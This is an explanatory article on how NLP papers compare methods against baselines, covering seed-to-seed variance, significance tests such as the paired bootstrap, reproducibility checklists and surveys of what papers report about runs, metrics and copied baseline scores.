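# How many models NLP papers compare, and what their results show about methods

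## What is being compared when a paper says one method beats another?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds programs to work with human language, such as those that translate, pick out the names in a news article, answer questions, or judge whether a review is favourable. In much of its research literature, researchers propose a new method, run it and an older one on the same examples, and report which scored higher. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2018) uses this as its simplified model of an NLP paper, which compares a new algorithm with a strong earlier one, called the baseline, and hypothesises that the new one is better. The neural networks of the 2010s entered the literature this way, and much of the work on large language models in 2026 still follows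 the pattern.

Suppose a paper on sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable contains this (invented) table:

| Method | Accuracy on the test set (%) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 90.8 |
| New method | 91.2 |

The new method is ahead by 0.4 points. If the test set holds 2,500 reviews, that means 2,280 correct answers against 2,270, a lead of ten reviews. How to interpret this lead depends on how the two scores were produced and what the reader takes the names in the left-hand column to stand for.

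### From labelled data to a published score

To get a score like 91.2, researchers first divide their labelled examples into a training set, a validation set (which many papers call the development set) and a test set. They use the training set to fit each model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its answers. They train several models this way, score each one on the validation set and keep the best. They then run only that model on the test set, which they have not used until then, and report its score in the paper. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) describes this sequence as the standard setup in machine learning, and the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) teaches the same routine. If the researchers in the invented paper trained 20 models, their table leaves out 19 of them.

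The baseline's 90.8 may have come about in the same way, or it may come from an earlier publication. *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2018) describes how researchers working on well-known shared datasets compare their own test score with published ones. In that case, someone else chose which result to report, perhaps years earlier and from fewer tries.

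Accuracy is the share of examples that a model labels correctly, and it misleads when one class is rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a pie company searching a million tweets for the 100 that mention its pies. A program that labels every tweet as irrelevant is right 99.99% of the time but finds none of the 100. For such tasks researchers use precision (P), the share of flagged items that are correct, and recall (R), the share of relevant items that the system finds. They combine the two in the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), which stays close to the lower of them. Among the 196 long papers at the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Dror and colleagues counted 78 that used F-scores and 67 that used accuracy.

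### One method, many trained models

The table lists methods by name, but the scores beside the names belong to two trained models. A method is the combination of the network's architecture, the training procedure, the data and the way of tuning. A trained model is one set of weights produced by following the method once. Reimers and Gurevych make the same distinction between a "learning approach" and a "model".

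Running the same training procedure twice produces different weights, because training usually starts from random initial weights, at least in part of the network, and takes the examples in random order. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one part. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, fixes these choices. Researchers also set hyperparameters before training, such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step). They look for good values by trying some out, and this search is another source of chance. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) ran 20 independent searches of up to 200 trials for each of several search techniques. The results varied on average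 about as much as they did when only the initial weights changed. With all the sources of variation combined, the spread was about as large as the typical published improvement.

How much scores vary between runs depends heavily on the task. Dodge and colleagues took BERT, a pretrained language model (one already trained on large amounts of text), and trained it further on four classification tasks, for a total of 2,100 runs. Within each task, the runs used the same hyperparameters and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small final layer, which held 0.0006% of the model's parameters. On a sentiment task with 67,000 training examples, the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average, was about 0.3 points. On RTE, a task with 2,500 training examples in which the model has to decide whether one sentence follows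 from another, it was 6.9 points, partly because some runs failed and did little better than always giving the most common answer. A lead of 0.4 points would be worth investigating on the sentiment task, but on RTE, which has 277 validation examples, it amounts to about one example.

Larger models still have this problem. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned recent open models to reason in Greek, saw no gain in accuracy, and built five more training corpora to find out what was wrong with the data. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than every difference they had been trying to explain. One bad run out of three is too little evidence to estimate how often such a collapse happens, but it undermines the assumption behind their earlier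 comparisons "that running recipe A twice would return x twice".

### What a significance test covers

Even after training is over and both sets of weights are fixed, chance still affects the scores, because the 2,500 reviews are a sample and another 2,500 would give slightly different results. Bouthillier and colleagues model this with a binomial distribution, as if each answer were the toss of a weighted coin. If a model errs with probability τ on each of n independent examples, the standard deviation of its measured accuracy is √(τ(1 − τ)/n). This formula matched fairly well the variation they observed when they resampled real data. For an accuracy of 91.2% on 2,500 reviews, the standard deviation is 0.57 points. The 95% confidence interval, a range from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions, extends about two standard deviations either way, from 90.1 to 92.3.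 The baseline's 90.8 lies well inside it.

That does not settle the comparison. Both models labelled the same reviews, and a review that is hard for one is probably hard for the other, so part of the luck cancels out. Researchers therefore compare the models example by example, often with the paired bootstrap. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with ten documents. Classifier A gets seven right and classifier B five, a difference of 0.20. The procedure draws ten documents at random from these ten, with replacement, so some may repeat and others may be left out, and computes the difference on this virtual test set. In their first two draws it is 0.00 and −0.10. After perhaps 100,000 draws, the differences form a distribution centred on the observed 0.20. If A were no better than B, the distribution would be centred on zero, so researchers correct for the shift by counting the draws in which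 the difference is at least 0.40, which is 0.20 above the centre. The share of such draws is the p-value, an estimate of how often luck in the choice of test examples would produce a lead of at least 0.20 if A were no better than B. If the p-value is below a threshold, usually 0.05, researchers call the difference statistically significant.

For the film reviews, the statistical significance of the new model's lead depends on how often the two models disagree. If the new model alone is right on 80 reviews and the baseline alone on 70, the lead of ten reviews, or 0.4 points, has a p-value of about 0.2. If they disagree on only 14 reviews and the new model is right on 12 of them, the same lead has a p-value below 0.01.

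The null hypothesis of such a test is only that these two fixed models would score the same on unlimited data from the source of the test set. (Jurafsky and Martin use the one-sided version, that A is not better than B.) Rejecting it supports the conclusion that one set of weights is better than another. The test doesn't involve retraining the models, so the p-value gives no information about what a second training run would produce. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, made this point about McNemar's test, which also uses the examples on which two models disagree. McNemar's test leaves out variation from the choice of training data and from randomness in training, and he advised researchers to use it only if they believe both are small. That assumption is often unsafe for neural networks.

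It is easy to move from a claim about models to a claim about methods without noticing. Jurafsky and Martin start their explanation with two classifiers and end it with the conclusion that "A is really a better algorithm than B". This move changes what counts as a false positive, a significant result where no real difference exists. With a threshold of 0.05, a sound test gives false positives in about 5% of comparisons between equally good models, but this limit does not apply to claims about methods. Two runs of the same method can produce models that really do differ in quality, and a significant result is then correct about the models but a false positive about the method. When Reimers and Gurevych compared a network with itself, they found such results far more often than 5% of the time.

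Researchers can also apply significance tests to training runs. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes a test in which the observations are scores from many trained models that share one set of hyperparameters and differ in as many random elements as possible. The null hypothesis is then about the method with those hyperparameters. The paper also warns that a p-value does not express whether the null hypothesis is true. Such tests are expensive for large models. For *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026), researchers retrained four variants of a language model with three seeds each, at a single scale, because doing so at every scale would have cost too much. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval has to extend 4.30 standard errors either way instead of about two (the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number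 of runs). The new design still beat all three alternatives at p < 0.005 because the gaps were large relative to the spread. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) has single runs in its main experiment and three runs for selected settings, which it describes as too few to establish significance. Both papers can be right, because whether three runs are enough depends on how large the gap is relative to the spread.

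### Four claims that the table might support

A reader could take a score of 91.2 against 90.8 as evidence for any of four claims. The most modest is that one trained model is better than the other. Anyone who wants to use the model itself needs only this claim. Dietterich gives the example of a company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells and wants the single most accurate classifier it can find to put in it. A large test set and a paired test can establish which model is better for data like the test data.

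A different claim is that the new method's best model is better under a given tuning budget, meaning a set number of trials or amount of computing time for finding a good configuration. The standard procedure comes close to testing this, since each row of the table reports the best model found in a search. But there is only one search per method, and the table does not give the length of either. Dodge and colleagues showed why the length matters. On a task of recognising paraphrases, earlier papers had reported validation scores of 90.7 and 88.0 for BERT. Dodge and colleagues ran BERT 625 times, changing only the seeds, and the best run reached 91.4, above the published 90.9 of two newer models, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They did not give the newer models 625 tries, and expected that those models would improve as well. The extra runs did not close the gap on RTE, where BERT's best run reached 77.3,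 far below RoBERTa's published 86.6.

Another possible claim is that the method usually gives better models. Dietterich gives the example of an email program that learns to filter junk mail from each user's own messages. Its maker must pick a learning algorithm without ever seeing most of the classifiers it will produce. Reimers and Gurevych offer two definitions of "usually better", either a higher average test score or a better than even chance that a model from one method beats a model from the other. These definitions can favor different methods. The three Greek scores of Kirouane and Petrocheilos average 73.8. A rival that scored 75.0 every time would have a higher average but would score below two of the three runs. Either definition requires evidence from several training runs of each method, and the table has only one of each.

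The widest claim is that the advantage holds for other data and other pretrained language models. Dietterich called the question of new domains perhaps the most fundamental and difficult one in machine learning. If both methods in the table build on BERT, the result also depends on one particular copy of BERT. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish the "artifact", a released set of weights, from the "procedure" that produced it. They repeated BERT's pretraining 25 times with different seeds. On most tasks the original scored within the range of the 25, but it beat all of them at spotting duplicate questions and did worse than them on SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark. Small differences in the training setup may account for some of this. Each pretraining run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips, and most researchers build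 on a released model because pretraining takes this much computation. Training the two methods a hundred more times on the same BERT would give better evidence of how they compare on that BERT, but not of whether the result holds for other language models.

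## How many training runs and settings do papers report?

Readers need to know how many models the researchers trained, and how they chose the ones in the table, to tell which of these claims a published comparison supports. Suppose the researchers in the invented film-review paper trained their new method five times, changing only the seed, and the five models scored 90.4, 90.7, 91.2, 90.9 and 90.8 on the test set. If they report the third model because it did best on the validation set, the table shows 91.2, which is 0.4 points above the baseline. If they report the mean of the five, the table shows 90.8, the same as the baseline.

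Papers often omit how many models the researchers trained or how much the scores varied. Some researchers train a single model per method, so nobody knows how much the score would change in a second run. Others train many models and mention only the one they kept. Others say they made several runs but report only the maximum or mean score, with no measure of spread. Supplying the missing information would take more computing time only for the single-run papers, since the other researchers already have the numbers. People who survey the literature have trouble telling these cases apart because they can count only what papers report.

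### Reporting before there was a checklist

In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) randomly sampled 50 papers with experimental results from the 2018 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), one of the field's main meetings. They checked which of ten pieces of information each paper reported. The counts and confidence intervals in this table are calculated from the percentages they published.

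| Information in the paper | Share (%) | Papers out of 50 | 95% confidence interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, validation and test splits | 92 | 46 | 81–98 |
| Best hyperparameter values (at least some) | 74 | 37 | 60–85 |
| Code | 30 | 15 | 18–45 |
| Validation accuracy | 24 | 12 | 13–38 |
| Computing hardware | 18 | 9 | 9–31 |
| Running time | 14 | 7 | 6–27 |
| Strategy for searching hyperparameters | 14 | 7 | 6–27 |
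| Distribution of scores | 10 | 5 | 3–22 |
| Number of hyperparameter trials | 10 | 5 | 3–22 |
| Bounds of the hyperparameter search | 8 | 4 | 2–19 |

Every paper contained at least one of the items that Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues recommend, and none contained all of them.

With only 50 papers, the survey can estimate small shares only roughly. Five papers (10%) gave a distribution of scores, and the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for that share runs from 3.3% to 21.8%. If the true share were 3.3%, a random sample of 50 would contain five or more such papers about once in 40 samples. If it were 21.8%, five or fewer would be equally rare. The survey also cannot rank the rarest items, since the counts of papers reporting the number of trials and the search bounds differ by one. But the gap between the 74% that gave winning hyperparameter values and the 10% that gave the number of trials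 is far too large to be due to chance.

In the survey, 37 papers gave their best hyperparameter values and five gave the number of trials, so at least 32 gave the best values without saying how many others the researchers had tried. This gap is the survey's best sign of unreported runs, though some of those researchers may have copied their values from earlier work and run no search.

The row for score distributions is harder to interpret because the 45 papers without one could contain single runs, unreported repeats, or averages without a spread. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues did not try to separate these cases, and did not need to for their purpose. They stressed that their recommendations were about reporting, not running additional experiments. For any paper with a hyperparameter search, they asked for the search bounds, the number of trials, the method of choosing values, the best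 configurations, and either the expected validation performance (the average best validation score after a given number of trials) or another measure of mean and variance.

They give two papers on BERT as examples. The paper that introduced BERT described some of the experimental set-up but gave no tuning budget. Phang, Févry and Bowman, who extended BERT, published the distribution of their validation results and stated that they had taken the best of 20 or 100 random initialisations, so readers know how many runs the reported maximum was chosen from.

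### What authors answered when a form asked them

In 2020 the main NLP conferences turned these proposals into the NLP Reproducibility Checklist, a form that authors had to fill in when they submitted a paper. For each item they answered Yes if the paper contained the information, No if it did not, and N/A if the item did not apply. They did not have to add anything to the paper.

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 of these forms. They came from EMNLP 2020 and 2021 and from the 2021 meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and its North American chapter (NAACL). The forms cover rejected papers as well as accepted ones, but not those that authors withdrew or organisers turned away without review. Smith and Dodge had helped to write the original list. Five items bear on runs and tuning:

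| Item | Yes (%) | No (%) | N/A (%) | Yes as a share of Yes and No (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact number of training and evaluation runs (two conferences) | 58.9 | 12.6 | 24.3 | 82 |
| Validation result for each test result | 51.4 | 29.5 | 17.8 | 64 |
| Bounds for each hyperparameter | 50.5 | 15.6 | 32.0 | 76 |
| Number of search trials (three conferences) | 39.2 | 23.5 | 37.3 | 63 |
| Summary statistics of the results | 37.1 | 26.6 | 34.4 | 58 |

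(NAACL let authors leave items blank, so most rows add up to less than 100.)

Some authors explained their N/A answers by commenting that they had trained no models or had taken their hyperparameters from previous work, and 22.0% of submissions had N/A for every hyperparameter question. The comments also show that some authors answered No when they meant that the item did not apply. The last column, which leaves out the N/A answers, is therefore only a rough guide to how often authors report an item when it applies.

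Taken at face value, the forms show a large improvement. Magnusson and colleagues compared the accepted papers in their data with the 50 papers from 2018 and found that the accepted papers had higher rates for eight of ten items. Authors said they gave search bounds in half of all submissions, compared with four of the 50 papers from 2018.

However, outsiders read the 2018 papers, while authors described their own papers on the later forms and may have overstated what they reported. At the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide code, but the figure fell to 27.7% when the checks of at least one reviewer were taken into account. If authors overstated search bounds to the same degree, the true share would be about 36%. Nobody has measured the degree for search bounds, but over 60% of the Yes answers would have to be false to bring the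 share down to 19%, the top of the interval for 2018. The later forms also include papers without experiments, which the 2018 sample left out, and this makes the rise look smaller. Reporting of search bounds therefore probably did rise, though it is hard to say by how much. It seems to have stalled after that, since no item differed by more than 6.6 points between conferences, apart from changes that Magnusson and colleagues attribute to the design of the forms.

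The figure for summary statistics pools answers to two different questions. At EMNLP 2020 and ACL 2021, the form asked whether papers showed how their results depended on the amount of tuning, using either expected validation performance or a mean and variance for each number of trials. 23.7% and 32.0% of authors answered Yes. At EMNLP 2021 and NAACL 2021, the form accepted any summary statistic, such as a mean, a variance or error bars, and 51.0% and 45.0% answered Yes. The 27-point rise at EMNLP in one year is mostly due to this change in wording. Because a mean alone was enough for a Yes under the new wording, the answers don't show how many papers also reported a measure of spread.

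At EMNLP 2021, 1,996 submissions claimed to state the exact number of training and evaluation runs, and 1,662 claimed to give summary statistics, so at least 334, about a tenth of all submissions, claimed to state the number of runs but not to give summary statistics. Some of these authors presumably made one run and said so, while others made several and published a single figure, probably a maximum. The item on runs also doesn't separate training from evaluation, so an author who trained one model and tested it three times could truthfully answer Yes.

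### Did reporting more help a paper get in?

Submissions with more Yes answers had a higher acceptance rate. Magnusson and colleagues grouped submissions by their number of Yes answers and fitted a straight line to the groups' acceptance rates. The line accounted for 53% of the variation between groups (r² = 0.53), but it would be a poor guide to whether a particular paper is accepted. For single items, the correlation between a Yes and acceptance was between −0.06 and 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. The link between groups doesn't necessarily mean that reporting causes acceptance, since careful researchers may both report more and write better papers.

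Answering Yes went with a below-average acceptance rate for three items: validation results, summary statistics, and the description of newly collected data. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the community may not yet have accepted these practices as norms. The correlation for summary statistics was only −0.02, too small to support much of a conclusion. Still, these data show no sign that reviewers rewarded authors for reporting how much their results varied.

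Authors answered Yes to every question in 664 submissions, about 6% of the total. These submissions had acceptance rates 3.3 to 9.9 percentage points below their conference's average. A likely reason is that some authors clicked Yes throughout just to get through the form. Reviewers could see the answers and apparently were not misled, but these forms still count towards the Yes rates in the table. The conferences did not publish the forms alongside the papers, so outsiders could not check the answers.

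### What researchers do with several seeds

A researcher who trains with several seeds has not necessarily measured a spread. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, looked at the purposes for which researchers use seeds. On 29 June 2021 he searched the ACL Anthology, the online archive of the field's papers, for the phrases "random seed" and "neural network". The archive's search page shows at most 100 results. Bethard took all of them, removed those that were not articles and those in which the seed did not initialise a network (some used it only to select data), and read the remaining 85. They date from 2015 to 2021. He sorted them into five uses, three of which he calls safe and two risky:

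| Use | What the researchers do | Articles | Bethard's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model selection | Train with several seeds and keep the best model on validation data | 12 | Safe |
| Ensemble creation | Train with several seeds and let the models vote | 13 | Safe |
| Sensitivity analysis | Show how much one method's results depend on the seed | 12 | Safe |
| Single fixed seed | Use the same seed throughout | 24 | Risky |
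| Performance comparison | Vary only the seed and compare the resulting score distributions of different methods | 24 | Risky |

By this count, 48 of the 85 articles (56%) contain a risky use. Researchers who fix one seed often say they do so for replicability. Bethard answers that the same seed does not guarantee the same result, since the software library TensorFlow has a history of giving different results from identical seeds, especially on graphics processors (GPUs). He adds that a seed is a hyperparameter, so a researcher who tries only one will tend to underestimate how well the method can perform. Reimers and Gurevych had recommended the seed-only comparisons, but Bethard objects that these cover only a small part of the models a method can produce.

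His categories can be regrouped by what the papers report. In 61 of the 85 articles, the researchers trained with more than one seed, but only the 36 with a sensitivity analysis or a seed-only comparison aimed to measure a spread of scores. In the rest, the researchers used seeds to select the best model or to build an ensemble that combines the votes of several models, and both give a single score. The 24 articles with a fixed seed are not necessarily single-run papers, because the researchers may have trained dozens of models with that seed while varying the learning rate.

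These shares do not apply to NLP as a whole, because the search found only articles that mention a random seed. Researchers who train once with a library's default settings have little reason to mention it, so Bethard thinks his sample underestimates the proportion of fixed-seed papers. He was also limited to 100 results, so which articles he saw depended partly on how the archive ranked them. He read the articles alone and gave each one a single category, choosing arbitrarily in the tiny fraction of cases where more than one applied. A comparison with a random sample gives a rough idea of the distortion. In Bethard's sample, 36 articles (42%) were concerned with a spread, while 10% of randomly drawn EMNLP 2018 papers reported a score distribution. The two surveys cover different years and use different definitions, but I would not expect that to explain a fourfold difference.

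### What the current checklist asks

In December 2021, the Responsible NLP Checklist replaced the separate ethics and reproducibility checklists at ACL Rolling Review, the peer-review service for the ACL's conferences (*Arr Changes December*, 2021). It draws partly on the list by Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues and includes three questions about runs and statistics.

In question C1, ACL Rolling Review asks authors for the number of parameters, the hardware and the total computing budget. The total should include all experiments, not just the final runs. A reader who also knows how much computing one run used can then roughly estimate how many runs the researchers made. Question C2 covers the experimental set-up, including the hyperparameter search and the best values. Authors should report the results of the search even where they stopped a run early or it did not lead to their best result.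 Question C3 covers whether the paper gives descriptive statistics, such as error bars, and makes clear whether a figure is a maximum, a mean or the result of a single run.

An author who followed all this guidance would leave little doubt about how a score was obtained, but the answers alone are less informative. C2 covers search bounds, number of trials and search method with one Yes, while the earlier form had a separate item for each. C3 combines two questions that can have different answers. Authors who trained one model and clearly labelled the result as a single run have met the second half of the question but perhaps not the first, so it is unclear which box they should tick.

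Error bars are ambiguous too. Under the guidance for C3, researchers can answer Yes if they report either error bars from runs with different seeds or Clopper–Pearson intervals around a result such as an accuracy. The width of a Clopper–Pearson interval does not depend on how many models they trained.

The checklist in *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) is more exact on this point. It asks authors to state which source of variation their error bars capture, such as initialisation or the data split, and whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. The researchers answered No, explaining that they report the validation loss of a single run because repeating full pretraining runs with new seeds is often prohibitively expensive. Readers learn from this answer that the runs were not repeated, which is more than a bare Yes to C3 would reveal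 about the number of runs.

Cost may have had a similar effect on the earlier forms. Magnusson and colleagues looked for items that tended to go together, and in one pattern, papers that reported runtime and hardware tended not to report validation results and summary statistics. They suggest that this pattern may come from long experiments, where researchers can describe the computation in detail but cannot afford to repeat it many times.

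### Do the answers match the papers?

ACL Rolling Review requires authors who answer Yes to a checklist question to name the section that contains the information, and those who answer No to give a reason or supply what is missing. Answering No is not in itself grounds for rejection. Submissions that systematically lack sections or reasons face rejection without review. Those with misleading answers can too, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Under the same announcement, completed checklists are public for accepted papers from EMNLP 2025 onwards, so outsiders can compare them with the papers.

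Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected 3,214 of these forms, 1,809 from the main conference and 1,405 from Findings, the companion track for papers that reviewers consider narrower or less thoroughly tested. They extracted the answers with a language model and checked a sample by hand, finding three errors in 2,911 items. Authors answered Yes to the questions on experiments more often than to those on risks and human annotators. In 50 main-conference forms (2.8%), authors said they had run no experiments but then answered Yes to a question about them. Contradictions of this kind appeared in 9.5% of main-conference forms in the part on data, code and other artefacts.

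Authors often gave little or no reason for answering No. Of 2,074 reasons in the main track, 213 were empty and 721 had ten words or fewer, about 45% in total, but the questions on experiments had the lowest rate of any part. Jinnath and Zhao count all these empty and short reasons as failures, though they concede that word count is a crude measure. For example, "We ran each setting once because of the cost" has nine words and would fail, but it answers C3 better than many longer sentences could.

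They did not check whether the Yes answers are true. They matched the sections that authors cited to the text of the papers, with a success rate of 90.9%, but did not have time to analyse whether those sections answer the questions. They came across papers whose authors cited the limitations section as a discussion of risks when it covered only technical details. Some authors may also have revised their papers after filling in the form, which would produce unintended mismatches.

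No published audit appears to have filled this gap for C2 and C3 by late 2026. An auditor would need to read the cited section of each paper and record how many models the researchers trained, how the models differed, and whether the reported score is a single result, a maximum or a mean. The forms, the papers and the links between them are already available for EMNLP 2025.

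## How many systems does a paper compare, and does it check the difference against chance?

Researchers who report every run of their own method still have to choose what to compare it with. In the invented film-review paper, they chose one baseline. If they had beaten ten, they would have better grounds for claiming that the new method is state of the art, meaning better than anything published before. But more comparisons also make it more likely that at least one difference will appear significant by chance. If the new method were exactly as good as each of the ten baselines, and the comparisons were independent, at least one would be significant at the 0.05 level about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Researchers can correct for this with methods such as Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues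 (2025) used it in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, which compared eight language models on 105 mathematics problems.

The number of systems a paper compares, meaning rows in its results table, can differ from the number of pretrained language models it tests. All eleven rows of the longer table could be ways of fine-tuning the same copy of BERT, in which case the ranking might not hold for another language model.

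### Counting systems and language models

It is hard to find a survey that directly counts how many systems each NLP conference paper compares, or how many papers check the difference against chance. The available surveys count related things, and each leaves out something different.

*Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues findings about existing AI models, for example that a certain model relies on a misleading shortcut. It used a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, to extract 1,026 findings from papers accepted at the 2024 and 2025 meetings of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference. Most of the findings from the 2025 papers are based on one model and one dataset, but a few are based on many more, up to 19 models or 11 datasets.

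These counts are per finding, and a single paper contributed as many as five. A paper with a separate observation about each of five models would enter the catalogue as five single-model findings. The papers most likely to be missing are those that propose a new method and report that it outperforms others. The researchers scored abstracts and peer reviews for keywords and kept the 972 highest-scoring papers, roughly the top 15%. Phrases such as "we find" raised a paper's score, while "we propose" and "outperforms" lowered it. Their definition of a finding also excludes claims about models that a paper's own authors trained.

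The extraction may also contain errors. A second language model, Claude Opus 5, checked the findings and disagreed about the key metric in about a fifth of the records. It confirmed every finding, so the check is little help in estimating the error rate. The catalogue does support the conclusion that claims about a single model are common in papers that analyse existing models at one machine learning conference.

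The best source on NLP conferences is *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* by Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026). (NLG is natural language generation, the branch of NLP in which programs produce text.) They used three language models to extract information from 14,171 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and INLG, a smaller conference on text generation. This information included every model that a paper used to generate text. After merging and checking the answers, they had 8,019 papers on text generation.

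The published figures are the number of distinct model names at each conference, not the number of models per paper. Because every name occurs in at least one paper, dividing the number of names by the number of papers gives a minimum for the average number of names per paper. The last column of this table gives that minimum for ACL's annual meetings.

| ACL meeting | Text-generation papers | Distinct model names | Minimum average per paper |
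|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 297 | 1,029 | 3.5 |
| 2021 | 243 | 751 | 3.1 |
| 2022 | 275 | 842 | 3.1 |
| 2023 | 463 | 1,211 | 2.6 |
| 2024 | 591 | 1,392 | 2.4 |
| 2025 | 1,096 | 2,221 | 2.0 |

So the average text-generation paper at ACL 2020 used at least three or four models, counting different versions of a model separately. The minimum falls in later years, but those papers may have tested just as many models, because each name is counted only once however many papers use it. If a hundred papers all test the same five models, they add only five names, and the minimum drops far below the true average of five. Such reuse is common. Over the six years, GPT-4 appears in 918 papers and GPT-4o in 905, while no other name appears in more than 601.

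The minimum also depends on the accuracy of the lists. When human annotators compared the extracted information with their own reading of 60 papers, the lists of models scored 2.52 out of 3 on average, tied for the lowest of 11 fields. Names listed in error would raise the minimum. An average also doesn't show how much papers vary, and a few papers with 30 models each could offset many with only one.

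*When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) assembled 1,864 comparative studies of large language models, many of them clinical. A study could qualify with only one model if it compared that model with human performance or an established benchmark. When a study tested several models, Gabashvili kept only the most recently released one, to measure how old the tested models were when the results came out. The median age was 474 days. Of the 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release.

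These data don't show how many systems each paper compares, but they do show one reason why counting is difficult. In one of the earlier reviews that Gabashvili drew on, 210 of 761 records named ChatGPT without a version. ChatGPT has run on many different models, so two studies that both list "ChatGPT" may have tested different systems.

### What 769 machine translation papers relied on

In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) read and annotated 769 machine translation papers published at ACL's main conferences from 2010 to 2020. Each paper compared at least two translation systems. They recorded what evidence each paper gave that one system was better, but not the exact number of systems compared.

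Nearly all of the 769 papers (98.8%) gave a BLEU score as evidence. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many of the short word sequences in a program's translation also occur in a human translation of the same text, with a penalty for translations that are too short. Of the papers, 74.3% relied on BLEU alone, with no other metric and no human judgment of overall quality. That share was 82.1% in 2019 and 2020. Researchers had proposed at least 108 metrics that they said were better, but 89% of these appeared in no translation paper at the conferences other than the one that introduced them. Marie and colleagues suspect that researchers kept using BLEU to stay comparable with earlier work, and sometimes because reviewers wanted it. One reviewer for ACL 2017 was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported only a different metric.

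The choice of metric can change which system wins. In the Conference on Machine Translation's 2020 competition, the NiuTrans system scored 26.6 BLEU for Japanese to English, and a joint entry by Tohoku University and two partners scored 25.5. The difference was significant under a paired bootstrap test. On chrF, a metric that compares sequences of characters and agrees better with human judgment, NiuTrans scored 0.535 and the Tohoku entry 0.536, and the difference was not significant. Human evaluators ranked the Tohoku entry first. NiuTrans probably does get higher BLEU scores on texts like these, but that doesn't mean it translates them better.

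The share of translation papers that report BLEU has since fallen, from 88.6% in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025 in Yang and colleagues' data. In 2025, 39.0% used COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings. The two surveys gathered their data differently, so it is better to measure the fall within the later one than across both.

### Why a copied score is weaker evidence than a rerun

To compare a new system with an old one, researchers can run the old one again or copy its score from an earlier paper. Copying saves time and money. It was rare in machine translation before 2015, but nearly 40% of the 2019 and 2020 papers that Marie and colleagues read included copied scores.

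One danger is that the two papers computed the score in different ways. Marie and colleagues took the Tohoku translations, applied various common processing steps to them and to the human reference translations, and computed BLEU again:

| Processing before scoring | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 25.5 |
| All letters in lower case | 26.9 |
| Text split into tokens | 26.7 |
| Aggressive splitting, with uniform punctuation | 27.8 |

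The highest score is 2.3 points above the lowest, although every score is for the same translations. A researcher who used the last procedure and copied a baseline score computed with the first could report a clear improvement for an identical system. SacreBLEU, a tool released in 2018, prevents this by standardising the calculation, if both papers use it with the same settings. Even in 2020, some papers that copied scores did not use it.

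The systems may also have learned from different data. Marie and colleagues trained one kind of English-to-German translation network on the same source data, changing only how they prepared it. The network scored 30.9 when they removed sentence pairs longer than 120 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 26.6 when they lowered the limit to 60. Papers rarely describe this filtering step because it is so common. They also seldom mention how they handle capital letters, and changing that moved the score by 0.6 points. The published settings fix a single random seed, so chance in training could explain some of the 0.6-point difference, but it is less likely to explain the 4.3-point gap.

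Of the 218 papers annotated from 2019 and 2020, 84 (38.5%) compared systems whose data or data preparation differed. Marie and colleagues checked for this only in papers that copied scores, which were nearly 40% of the total, or at most about 87. Almost every paper that copied scores therefore made such a comparison. Some of the differences were probably small, but readers cannot tell how much of a new system's lead comes from the method and how much from the data.

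Copying a baseline's score also rules out a paired significance test, because the test requires the old system's answer to each test example, not just its total score. The result depends on how often the two models disagree, which researchers can't work out from a copied 90.8.

*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) compares a model named Jev with published scores from 24 papers at ACL venues. It resamples Jev's results using 10,000 bootstrap samples of the test items and treats the published scores as exact. This is a reasonable way to handle missing data, and the study states it openly, but the resulting intervals can be too wide or too narrow.

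If the film-review researchers did the same, they would treat 90.8 as exact and give the 0.4-point lead a standard deviation of 0.57 points, which is the uncertainty of the 91.2 alone. The correct standard deviation for a paired comparison depends on the number of disagreements. It is 0.15 points for 14 disagreements, about 0.57 for 200 and 0.8 for 400. The shortcut therefore overstates the uncertainty if the models mostly make the same mistakes and understates it if they mostly make different ones.

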